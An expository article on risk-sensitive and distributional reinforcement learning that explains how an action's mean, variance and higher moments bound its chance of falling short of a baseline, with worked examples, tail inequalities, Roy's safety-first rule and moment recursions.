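# Risk-sensitive and distributional reinforcement learning: judging actions by the chance of doing worse than a baseline

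## What does an action's expected return leave out?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn numerical rewards. The agent usually ranks its options by expected return, the average total reward that would follow each one. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent's objective includes the spread of outcomes, or the worst of them, as well as the average. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probability of each return an action might bring. Both fields bear on the practical question of how likely an action is to leave the agent worse off than an alternative it could have had.

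### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans and whose state is either high or low charge. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on low charge it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on low charge sometimes drains the battery completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

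A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. Tossing a coin to choose between searching and waiting is another.

The return is the total reward from a point onward, usually with less weight on later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

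Chance affects both the rewards and the states, so the return is random, and the same robot following the same policy will get higher returns on some days than on others. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The value of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists have a near equivalent for the return, the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs.

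Values can be computed without listing every possible future, because the return has a simple recursive form: it equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation,

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,],$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that reward r and next state s′ follow. In words, the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

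Sutton and Barto use a small grid to show how expected returns are calculated. The agent moves in one of four directions at random, most moves give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The four neighbours of the centre cell have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and 0.9 times that is about 0.7, the value of the centre cell. One special cell gives a reward of 10 for any move but sends the agent to an edge cell whose value is −1.3. The special cell's value is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. The calculation passes only the mean return between cells and leaves out everything else about the returns.

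### Two actions with the same mean

To ask whether an action turned out badly, one needs something to compare it with. That is the baseline: a fixed number, a default action or an existing policy. The shortfall probability is the probability that the return is lower than the baseline, P(G < b) for a fixed baseline b. (A default action or policy usually has a random return of its own, which complicates the comparison.)

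Suppose the baseline pays 10.5 for certain and the agent may instead take one of two risky actions, A or B.

| | Baseline | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 10.5 for certain | 12 (90%) or 2 (10%) | 10 (90%) or 20 (10%) |
| Mean | 10.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Variance | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Third central moment | 0 | −72 | +72 |
| Chance of less than 10.5 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Size of the shortfall when it happens | none | 8.5 | 0.5 |

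Action A does worse than the baseline one time in ten and action B nine times in ten, but an agent that maximises expected return prefers either action to the baseline and is indifferent between them. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does not distinguish them either. A pays 1 above the mean nine times in ten and 9 below it one time in ten, so its variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. B pays 1 below the mean nine times in ten and 9 above it one time in ten, so its variance is also 9, because squaring removes the difference in sign.

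The third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, differs between A and B because cubing a deviation keeps its sign. For A it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−729) = −72, and for B it is +72. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation (here 3³ = 27) removes the units and gives the skewness, about −2.7 for A and +2.7 for B. Negative skewness typically goes with a long tail of rare low outcomes, and positive skewness with a long tail of rare high ones. B is A's mirror image around 11, so every even central moment is the same for both, including the fourth, which is 657.

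Action A seldom falls short, but ordinary attitudes to skewness count against it, even for a cautious agent. Most investors prefer large positive skewness, according to *Convex scalarizations of the mean-variance-skewness-kurtosis problem in portfolio selection* (2023), because negative skewness brings the risk of occasional heavy losses. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that neglecting such attitudes may partly explain why measured risk aversion often predicts people's real behaviour poorly. They point to prudence, a preference that can capture a dislike of negatively skewed risks and that a measure of risk aversion alone misses.

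So a person who dislikes left skew takes B and accepts a small shortfall most of the time, while a person who wants to fall short less often takes A. Neither is making a mistake. A rarely falls short, but when it does, the shortfall is large. Averaged over all outcomes, the shortfall is 0.85 for A and 0.45 for B. The choice of risk measure, a rule that turns a return distribution into one number, determines how to weigh the frequency of shortfalls against their size. The comparison also depends on the baseline. If it drops from 10.5 to 9, B never falls short, while A still does 10% of the time.

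### Why the average became the standard

The convention goes back to the origins of the field. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving multi-stage decision problems by relating each stage to the next. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he noted that once a decision fixes only the probabilities of the outcomes, it is "in general meaningless to speak of maximizing the return", so "we must agree" to measure a policy by some average. In one of his examples, a delicate machine can dig in either of two gold mines and may break beyond repair at each use. The objective is the expected amount of gold mined before the machine breaks. It does not separately account for the chance of getting no gold.

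In the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) argues that expected values characterise randomness poorly. He quotes Bellman's 1957 description of the use of an average as "fairly unanimously accepted" and gives a counterexample from biology. In a 1980 experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, well-fed birds preferred a steady supply of food to a 50–50 gamble, while hungry birds preferred the gamble. A natural reading is that the hungry birds needed more than the steady supply offered, though the preference reversal alone does not prove it.

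The average also has a great computational advantage, because the expected sum of two rewards is the sum of their expectations, even when the rewards depend on each other. The Bellman equation relies on this. Shortfall probabilities don't add up this way, so knowing the probability at each step is not enough to work out the probability for the whole sequence. If an agent takes A twice, independently, its total has a 19% chance of falling below 21, which is twice the baseline. A third action, which pays 12 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, has the same 10% chance as A of falling below the baseline of 10.5 in a single try. Over two independent tries, its chance of totalling less than 21 is only 1%, because one good payoff makes up for one bad one.

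Repetition is another reason to judge actions by their mean return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that if an agent averages the returns that follow each visit to a state, the average converges to the state's value as the number of visits grows. Over 100 independent tries, the chance that the total falls below 100 times the baseline is about 4.0% for A and 2.4% for B. Both risks are now small, and B, which looked far worse on a single try, is slightly safer than A. An agent that will face the same choice hundreds of times and cares only about the total has little reason to consider more than the mean. The argument is much weaker when the choice comes only once or when one bad outcome ends the series.

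Expected return also has a theoretical defence in Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. It proves that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, independence, requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

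A preference about thresholds can satisfy the first four axioms and fail the fifth. For example, suppose an agent wants a total of at least 2 and cares about nothing else. A single unit is worthless to it if no more will follow but decisive if exactly one more will, so no fixed reward for that unit can represent both cases. The theorem therefore justifies expected return for agents whose preferences satisfy all five axioms, but does not establish whether a given person's or designer's preferences do.

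### Evaluating policies by the mean alone

Researchers commonly test a trained policy by running it many times and reporting the average return. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out that infinitely many return distributions share any given mean. They give the example of two robots with equal expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the other cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day. They think most users would want the second robot, but the average doesn't reflect that preference. They therefore propose scoring a policy by its mean return minus α times its spread, where the user picks α according to how much consistency matters.

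Flageat and colleagues compared policies with different mean returns on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, using 256 runs of each policy and ten training repetitions per algorithm. On Ant with noise in the robot's actions, SAC, a widely used algorithm, earned a mean return of 6,752 with a spread of 119. An evolution strategy, which improves a policy by randomly perturbing its parameters, earned 4,790 with a spread of 0.55 when it was also rewarded for consistency. The steadier policy ranks higher only for a user willing to give up more than about 17 units of mean return to reduce the spread by one unit. With noise only in the starting position, SAC had a mean of 7,269 and a spread of just 1.7, so a user would have to give up more than 1,300 units of mean per unit of spread before the ranking changed, which few would do. Flageat and colleagues describe the evolution strategies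 as more consistent under every kind of noise, but their HalfCheetah results are mixed. Under action noise, for example, the plain evolution strategy had a wider spread than TD3, another standard algorithm.

Their measure of spread is the median distance from the median return, which they chose because a few freak runs barely affect it. The more important weakness here is that rare bad outcomes barely affect it either. If all the superb breakfasts score the same, more than half of the first robot's returns equal the median, so its measured spread is zero even though it sometimes burns the eggs. Actions A and B also have a spread of zero. Using the standard deviation instead, as the paper does in some comparisons, gives both actions a score of 11 − 3α, so the two tie for every α.

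Trained agents can have similar mean returns but different spreads. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated world with a puddle, where returns vary widely. An ordinary agent learned to go straight through the puddle, while two agents with a penalty on variance learned to go round it. Their mean returns were comparable to the ordinary agent's, with 40–50% less variance. Variance alone is not enough to tell whether the route through the puddle resembled A, with rare disasters, or B, with rare windfalls.

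### Chance and ignorance

The percentages for A and B describe outcome randomness (aleatoric uncertainty), the spread of returns that remains even when the agent knows the environment fully. Estimation uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is doubt that more data would reduce. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), which side of a die comes up is outcome randomness, and not knowing how many sides the die has is estimation uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, outcome randomness comes from the rewards, the changes of state and the policy's own random choices (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026). A value averages over this randomness, so in a known environment it is a single number. When the agent is unsure of the environment's probabilities, the value itself becomes uncertain. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds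 on this distinction. Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same decision. An agent that has tried A five times has a 59% chance of never having seen the payoff of 2, and might well believe that A always pays 12. Further trials would correct that belief, but A would still fall short of the baseline one time in ten.

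## How much do the mean, the variance and higher moments say about the chance of doing worse?

The mean and variance limit an action's shortfall probability but don't determine it. If the mean return is far above the baseline and the spread is small, most outcomes must beat the baseline, whatever the shape of the distribution. Tail inequalities turn this into an upper bound on the shortfall probability. Here the baseline b is a fixed number, and the agent knows the return's mean μ and variance v exactly. The margin m = μ − b is how far the mean return is above the baseline.

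### Markov, Chebyshev and Cantelli

Markov's inequality applies to any random quantity X that is never negative. For every k > 0,

$$P(X \ge k) \le \frac{E[X]}{k}.$$

If X is never negative, the outcomes with X ≥ k contribute at least k × P(X ≥ k) to the average and the others contribute at least zero, so P(X ≥ k) is at most the average divided by k. For example, if the average wait for a bus is 10 minutes, at most one wait in five lasts 50 minutes or longer. The computer scientist Aaronson makes this inequality the second step of a ten-step plan in *How to upper-bound the probability of something bad*, after checking whether the trivial bound of 1 is good enough.

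Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be high, but a return G can be negative, and a shortfall is a low return. If G never exceeds a ceiling M, then M − G is never negative, and applying the inequality to it shows that P(G ≤ b) is at most (M − μ)/(M − b), where μ is the mean return and b is a baseline below M. For action A of the previous section, whose ceiling is 12, the bound is 1/1.5, or 67%, and the true probability is 10%. For action B, whose ceiling is 20, the bound is 9/9.5, or 95%, and the true probability is 90%.

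Chebyshev's inequality needs no ceiling. It is Markov's inequality for the squared deviation (G − μ)², which is never negative and has mean v:

$$P(|G-\mu| \ge m) \le \frac{v}{m^2}.$$

Savage points out in *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, a 1952 catalogue for the US National Bureau of Standards, that many other inequalities follow from Markov's in the same way, by applying it to a suitable function of the random quantity.

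Chebyshev's bound covers deviations in both directions, although only the low ones are shortfalls. Cantelli's inequality, published in 1928, bounds the low side alone. Let X = μ − G be the amount by which the return falls below its mean, so that X has mean 0 and variance v. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives the bound by adding a constant u ≥ 0 before squaring:

$$P(X \ge m) \le P\big((X+u)^2 \ge (m+u)^2\big) \le \frac{v+u^2}{(m+u)^2}.$$

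The second step is Markov's inequality again. The right-hand side is smallest at u = v/m, which gives

$$P(G \le b) \le \frac{v}{v+m^2}.$$

This bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance and a positive margin. No tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone, because a distribution with two outcomes reaches this one exactly. Its return equals b with probability v/(v + m²) and μ + v/m otherwise, which gives a mean of μ and a variance of v. A return of exactly b is not strictly a shortfall, but lowering that outcome slightly makes it one and hardly changes the moments.

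The names of these bounds can mislead, so the formulas are a better guide. The two-sided bound is v/m² and the one-sided bound is v/(v + m²). *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments* (Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi, 2026) calls the one-sided bound "the Chebyshev inequality" when applying it to the difference between two actions' returns. Savage lists it under the name of Uspensky, whose 1937 textbook set it as an exercise.

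Suppose an action has a mean return of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the baseline is still 10.5. The margin is 6, or two standard deviations. Chebyshev's bound is 9/36 = 0.25 and Cantelli's is 9/45 = 0.20. If the returns are normally distributed, the shortfall probability is about 0.023. Cantelli's bound is almost nine times as large because it must also hold for an action that returns 10.5 one time in five and 18 otherwise, which has the same mean and variance.

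Actions A and B each have a margin of 0.5 and a variance of 9. Chebyshev's formula gives 36, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Cantelli's gives 9/9.25, or 0.973, for both actions. This is close to the true probability for B and far above it for A. No formula that uses only the mean and variance could do much better, because it would give both actions the same bound, and any bound below 0.9 would be wrong for B.

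### Searching for the worst distribution

Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, treat all such bounds as answers to one optimisation problem, which is to find the distribution with the given moments that makes the bad event most likely. They call a bound tight if no smaller number would be valid. Chebyshev posed a version of the problem in 1874, and his student Markov solved it ten years later.

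The problem has a second form, its dual, which is often easier to solve. In the dual, one looks for a polynomial in the return that is at least 1 wherever the return falls short and at least 0 everywhere else. The average of this polynomial can't be less than the shortfall probability, and the moments are enough to calculate it. For the action with mean 16.5 and standard deviation 3, a suitable polynomial is

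$$q(x) = \left(\frac{18-x}{7.5}\right)^2.$$

The polynomial (18 − G)²/7.5² equals 1 at the baseline of 10.5, grows as the return G drops further, and is never negative, so its average is at least the chance of a return of 10.5 or less. With a mean return of 16.5 and a variance of 9, the average of (18 − G)² is 1.5² + 9 = 11.25. Dividing by 7.5² gives 0.20, which is Cantelli's bound. The worst-case distribution has only two payoffs, 10.5 and 18, where the polynomial equals 1 and 0.

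With more moments, the polynomial can have a higher degree and fit the event more closely. For a single random quantity, Bertsimas and Popescu show that solving a semidefinite program (a standard type of convex optimisation problem) gives the tight bound efficiently for any number of known moments. With several random quantities and moments of order three or higher, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

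The same search can use other facts about the distribution. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) derives bounds from the range, the mean and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. For A this distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. This is the largest possible value for a distribution between 2 and 12 with a mean of 11, and it requires all the probability to be at 2 and 12. Only A meets these conditions, so the three facts together imply that its shortfall probability is exactly 10%. Known ranges are common in reinforcement learning. For example, if every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the return lies between 0 and 10.

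### Assuming a single peak

The worst-case distribution for Cantelli's inequality has two separate spikes, but many real distributions are unimodal, meaning they have one peak and fall away on either side. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed in 1980 that assuming unimodality reduces Chebyshev's bound to 4/9 of its value, provided the deviation is at least about 1.63 standard deviations. Pukelsheim later proved the result with elementary calculus.

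Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derived the version that matters for shortfalls. They shift the variable by a constant, as in the proof of Cantelli's inequality, and obtain

$$P(G \le b) \le \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{v}{v+m^2} \quad \text{when } m^2 \ge \tfrac{5}{3}v.$$

For smaller margins the bound is (4/3) × v/(v + m²) − 1/3. At a margin of two standard deviations, assuming a single peak reduces Cantelli's bound from 0.20 to 0.089.

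Mercadier and Strobel tested the assumption of a single peak on the stock returns of 1,748 firms in 44 countries. After they adjusted quarterly returns for changing volatility, statistical tests failed to reject a single peak in 96% of cases and normality in only 54%. This doesn't prove that the returns have a single peak, but that looks a safer assumption than normality for these data. They also compared the bound on the worst 1% of daily returns with the actual figure in nearly 11 million 60-day windows and found no violations. This second test was easy to pass, because the bound lies 6.6 standard deviations from the mean and no observation in a sample of 60 can be more than about 7.7 standard deviations from the sample's mean.

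The returns of a robot that either reaches its goal or crashes are likely to have two peaks, so stock returns are a poor guide to them. With two peaks, the single-peak bound can be false. For example, the action that returns either 10.5 or 18 has a 20% chance of returning 10.5 or less, more than twice the bound's maximum of 8.9%.

### Skewness and kurtosis

Although A and B differ in skewness, including the third moment in the bound doesn't by itself help to separate them unless the return has a known limit. A tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss can produce any skewness while leaving the mean and variance almost unchanged. Adding such an outcome to Cantelli's worst case gives a distribution with the required skewness and nearly the same shortfall probability.

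Limiting the fourth moment blocks this trick, because an outcome extreme enough to change the skewness has a huge effect on the fourth moment. The usual measure is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, worked out exactly how much a limit on kurtosis helps when the skewness is unknown. If the margin is t standard deviations, with t > 1, and the kurtosis is at most κ, the tight bound is

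$$\frac{\kappa-1}{(t^2-1)^2+\kappa-1} \quad \text{when } \kappa \le t^2-1+\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

For a larger κ, Cantelli's bound remains the best possible, because Cantelli's two-point distribution has a kurtosis of t² − 1 + 1/t² and any limit at or above that figure still allows it. At t = 2 the cut-off is 3.25, so limiting the kurtosis to 3 lowers the bound slightly, from 0.20 to 2/11 (about 0.182), but a limit of 5 has no effect.

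Knowing a bound on the kurtosis helps much more further out in the tail. Cantelli's inequality guarantees a shortfall probability of at most 1% only if the mean is at least 9.95 standard deviations above the baseline, but 3.88 standard deviations are enough if the kurtosis is at most 3.

Skewness becomes useful once the kurtosis is known too. Carnero, León and Ñíguez (2025), in *New bounds for tail risk measures*, use a 1987 inequality by Bhattacharyya that combines them. Let s be the skewness of the shortfall variable X = μ − G, which is positive when returns have a long lower tail. The bound is

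$$\frac{h}{h(1+t^2)+(t^2-st-1)^2}, \qquad h = \kappa - s^2 - 1,$$

and it requires h and t² − st − 1 to be positive. With a kurtosis of 5 and a margin of two standard deviations, the bound is 18.8% if the returns have a skewness of −1 and 7.5% if they have a skewness of +1. The direction of the long tail now matters, as it should. Li and colleagues note that Bhattacharyya's bound is not always tight.

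Carnero and colleagues compared bounds on the worst 1% of outcomes for a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution often used to model stock returns. The four-moment bound was 1.7 to 2.2 times as far out as the true value, and the single-peak bound was 2.3 to 2.6 times as far out.

The first four moments of A and B determine their shortfall probabilities exactly. Kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus 1, and only two-point distributions reach that minimum. A has a squared skewness of 7.11 and a kurtosis of 657/81 = 8.11, so it is at the minimum, and so is B. Only one distribution has A's first four moments, and its shortfall probability is 10%. If the agent didn't know the skewness, no number of even moments could bring the bound below 90% for either action, because A and B have the same even moments.

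### Exponential bounds

Chernoff's bound applies Markov's inequality to an exponential function of the return. For any λ > 0, a return of b or less means that e^(−λG) is at least e^(−λb), so

$$P(G \le b) \le e^{\lambda b}\,E\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big].$$

The bound is tightest at the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. The expectation depends on all the moments. For normal returns, the resulting bound is e^(−t²/2), which is 0.135 at two standard deviations, compared with a true probability of 0.023.

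Anyone who knows the whole distribution of a single return can calculate the shortfall probability directly. Chernoff's exponential bound is most useful for sums of many independent terms. The distribution of such a sum is hard to work out, but the expectation of its exponential is a product with one factor per term. For 1,000 independent tries of A, the chance that the total falls below 1,000 times the baseline is at most 3.5% by Cantelli's inequality and at most about five in a million by Chernoff's bound. For a single try of A, Chernoff's bound is 98.8%, which is looser than Cantelli's.

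*The Variance of Thought* makes a similar point about Bernstein's inequality, an exponential bound that uses only the variance and the range. Li uses tail bounds to bound how often a language model samples an unusually good next token. For a single draw of the quantity of interest, which lies between −1 and 1, Bernstein's bound never drops below 0.446, even as the variance goes to zero. Cantelli's bound goes to zero with the variance, and it is exact when the model has two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The return of one episode is also a single draw. It is a sum of many rewards, but they usually depend on each other through the states, so the version of Bernstein's inequality for sums of independent terms does not apply directly.

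### What each bound needs

The table gives each bound at a margin of two standard deviations, and the margin at which it guarantees a shortfall probability of at most 1%.

| What the agent knows | Bound at a margin of 2 standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance (Chebyshev) | 0.25 | 10 |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | 0.20 | 9.95 |
| The same, and kurtosis at most 3 | 0.182 | 3.88 |
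| The same, with kurtosis 3 and skewness 0 | 0.105 | 3.75 |
| Mean, variance and a single peak | 0.089 | 6.59 |
| Normal returns (Chernoff) | 0.135 | 3.03 |
| Normal returns (exact) | 0.023 | 2.33 |

When the margin is two standard deviations, assuming that the distribution has a single peak tightens the bound on the chance of doing worse more than limiting its kurtosis does. At the 1% level, it helps much less than the kurtosis limit. The single-peak assumption multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9, but at large margins the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the margin in standard deviations. With a limit on kurtosis, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/t⁴.

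Fewer of the bounds apply as the tail of large losses gets heavier. Chernoff's is the first to fail, because it requires the average of e^(−λG) to be finite for some λ > 0, so large losses must become rare at least exponentially fast. Lognormal losses don't meet this condition, although all their moments are finite. The kurtosis bounds need a finite fourth moment, which Student's t distribution lacks at four or fewer degrees of freedom. At two or fewer, it has no finite variance either, so the bounds of Chebyshev, Cantelli and Vysochanskij–Petunin no longer apply.

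Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep every moment of the return finite, so formally none of this can happen. In practice the higher moments may still be hard to estimate, because a few extreme outcomes dominate them. For A, the payoff of 2 accounts for 99.9% of the fourth central moment. Carnero and colleagues found sample kurtosis values from 5.5 to 60.5 for the stocks of large US companies, even with 1,000 days of returns per stock. An agent that uses too low an estimate gets a bound that looks tight but may be false.

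### Roy's safety-first rule

The use of such a bound to make decisions goes back to the economist A. D. Roy. In 1952, the year Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by their mean and variance, Roy argued that investors should put safety first by minimising the chance of disaster, meaning a return below some critical level. According to *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability*, Roy considered a single investment period and used Chebyshev's inequality to obtain a workable criterion.

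An investor who knows only the mean and standard deviation of each investment can't calculate the chance of disaster, but can minimise Chebyshev's bound on it, v/m². This is the same as maximising m/√v, the margin in standard deviations. Cantelli's bound leads to the same choice, because it also depends only on this ratio and falls as the ratio rises. If the critical level is the return on a riskless asset, the ratio is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance.

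Suppose one investment has a mean return of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. If disaster is a return below 10.5, the mean returns are 2 and 1.9 standard deviations above that level, so Roy's rule picks the first investment despite its lower mean. If disaster is a return below 12, they are 1.5 and 1.6 standard deviations above it, and the rule picks the second. The investor therefore has to choose the disaster level with some care.

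When the baseline is above the mean, the upper bounds give no information, but Cantelli's inequality, applied to the other side, shows that the shortfall probability is at least m²/(v + m²), where m is the distance between the mean and the baseline and v is the variance. An action whose mean is two standard deviations below the baseline therefore falls short at least 80% of the time. More variance lowers this bound, and if the returns are normal, it also lowers the shortfall probability itself. An agent that cares only about reaching the baseline then has a reason to gamble, like the hungry birds in Bellemare's example.

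### When a bound ranks actions wrongly

Roy's rule ranks actions correctly if their return distributions have the same shape and differ only in mean and spread. When returns are normal, for example, a larger margin in standard deviations always means a lower shortfall probability. If the shapes differ, the ranking can be wrong even when the margins are large.

Suppose the baseline is 10.5 and one action has normally distributed returns with mean 16.5 and standard deviation 3. A second action returns just under 10.5 with probability 13.8% and 19.2 otherwise, which gives it a mean of 18 and the same standard deviation. Its mean is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 2 for the first action. The second action is better by Roy's rule and has the lower Cantelli bound, 13.8% compared with 20%. But its true shortfall probability is also 13.8%, the worst possible for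 its mean and variance, while the first action's is only 2.3%, far below its bound.

Unusually high payoffs also raise the variance, so using variance to measure risk penalizes good surprises. Suppose the baseline is 10.5 and an action pays 10 one time in ten and 12 otherwise. The Cantelli bound on its chance of falling short is 18%. If half of the 12s become 40s, the new action is never worse than the old one and still falls short 10% of the time, but its bound rises to 51%. An agent that preferred actions with lower bounds would therefore choose the old action.

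Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, adapts Roy's criterion to non-normal returns using the Cornish–Fisher expansion, an approximation that corrects the normal distribution for skewness and higher moments. The adapted criterion matches the Sharpe ratio when returns are normal. It also respects first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that it does not rank an action lower for having a higher chance of reaching every level of return, so it avoids the mistake in the example with the payoffs of 40. But it only approximates the shortfall probability and, unlike Cantelli's inequality, does not guarantee an upper bound on that probability.

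Using more information doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Chernoff's bound uses the whole distribution, but for a single try it puts the chance of falling short at no more than 98.8% for A and 98.3% for B. This makes B look slightly safer, although it actually falls short nine times as often as A.

If two actions both have mean returns above the baseline and both returns vary, the means and variances alone cannot determine which action falls short more often. Each action's shortfall probability could be anything from zero up to its Cantelli bound, so the two ranges always overlap. The order is certain only in cases such as when one action's mean is two standard deviations above the baseline and the other's is two standard deviations below it. The first action then falls short at most 20% of the time, and the second at least 80% of the time.

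A bound is more reliable for deciding whether to accept an action than for ranking actions. If a designer can tolerate a 5% chance of a shortfall, Cantelli's inequality justifies accepting any action with a margin of at least 4.36 standard deviations, whatever the shape of its distribution. But this test also rejects many safe actions. If returns are normal, for example, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations is enough.

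## How are the variance and higher moments of the return computed?

The tail bounds use the mean and variance of the return, and sometimes its skewness and kurtosis. An agent that knows its environment can calculate all of these for a fixed policy with recursions like the Bellman equation. M. J. Sobel derived these recursions for discounted MDPs in 1982, as Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor report in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016).

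### The second moment

Let G be the return from state s, R the next reward, S′ the next state and G′ the return from S′. Then G = R + γG′, and squaring both sides gives

$$G^2 = R^2 + 2\gamma R G' + \gamma^2 G'^2.$$

In an MDP, the reward just received has no influence on later events once the next state is known. The average of RG′ is therefore the average of R × V(S′), where V is the value, or mean return. The average of G′² is the average of the second moment at S′. The second moment M₂ thus satisfies

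$$M_2(s) = E\big[R^2 + 2\gamma R\,V(S') + \gamma^2 M_2(S')\big].$$

The average is over the policy's action, the reward and the next state. To evaluate a particular first action, the agent fixes that action and averages over the reward and next state. The variance of the return from state s is M₂(s) − V(s)², where M₂(s) is the return's second moment and V(s) is its mean.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and state s0 gives a reward of 0 and leads with equal chance to s1 or s2. State s1 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while s2 gives 0 or 4 with equal chance and ends it. The means at s1 and s2 are 10 and 2, and the second moments are 100 and (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The reward at s0 is 0, so the first two terms of the second-moment recursion are zero. At s0, the mean is 0.5 × (10 + 2)/2 = 3, the second moment is 0.25 × (100 + 8)/2 = 13.5, and the variance is 13.5 − 9 = 4.5.

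This example is small enough to check by listing every possible return. After discounting, the return from s0 is 5 with probability 50%, 2 with probability 25% and 0 with probability 25%. The mean is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and the second moment is 12.5 + 1 = 13.5, as before.

If the reward at s0 were 1 instead of 0, the mean would rise to 4. The recursion would give a second moment of 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 6 + 13.5 = 20.5, and the variance would still be 20.5 − 16 = 4.5, because adding a fixed reward shifts every return by the same amount.

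### Higher moments

The same steps work for any power of the return. Expanding (R + γG′)ⁿ by the binomial theorem gives

$$M_n(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\gamma^k\, E\big[R^{\,n-k} M_k(S')\big], \qquad M_0 = 1,\; M_1 = V.$$

For the third moment this is E[R³ + 3γR²V(S′) + 3γ²R M₂(S′) + γ³M₃(S′)]. In the expression for the nth moment, only the last term contains the nth moment, and the other terms contain all the lower moments. An agent can therefore solve for the mean first, then the second moment, and so on, with one linear equation per state at each stage.

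Each stage can also be solved by iteration, starting from a guess and applying the recursion repeatedly. Once the lower moments are correct, each pass multiplies the largest error in the nth moment by at most γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, at most 90% of that error remains after each pass for the mean, and at most 81% for the second moment.

The agent can also update all the moments together instead of finishing one before starting the next. Kaya and colleagues prove that this converges when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If errors in higher moments are given less weight, each pass multiplies the total error by at most γ. The remaining error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change made by one more pass, so the agent can stop when that change is small enough. Their recursion also covers joint moments of the returns from two actions, which matter when the baseline is random. Without discounting, γ no longer shrinks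 the error, but Tamar and colleagues show that the equations for the first two moments still have a unique solution if the policy is sure to end the episode eventually.

For s0, the recursion gives a third moment of 64.5 and a fourth of 316.5. The corresponding central moments are −3 and 28.5, so the skewness is about −0.31 and the kurtosis about 1.41. Cantelli's inequality shows that the chance of a return of 0 or less is at most 33%. Bhattacharyya's four-moment bound uses the extra moments to lower this limit to 25%, which is the true probability.

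### A recursion for the variance itself

The variance also has a recursion of its own. It uses the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(S') - V(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse a single step turned out than the agent expected. Its average is zero when V is correct. The deviation of the return from its mean splits into this surprise and the deviation that remains after the step:

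$$G - V(s) = \delta + \gamma\,\big(G' - V(S')\big).$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, 2γδ(G′ − V(S′)). For any given next state, G′ is on average equal to V(S′), whatever happened in the step before, so the cross term averages to zero. What remains is

$$\sigma^2(s) = E\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2 \sigma^2(S')\big],$$

where σ² is the variance of the return. This is a Bellman equation with the squared TD error as the reward and γ² as the discount.

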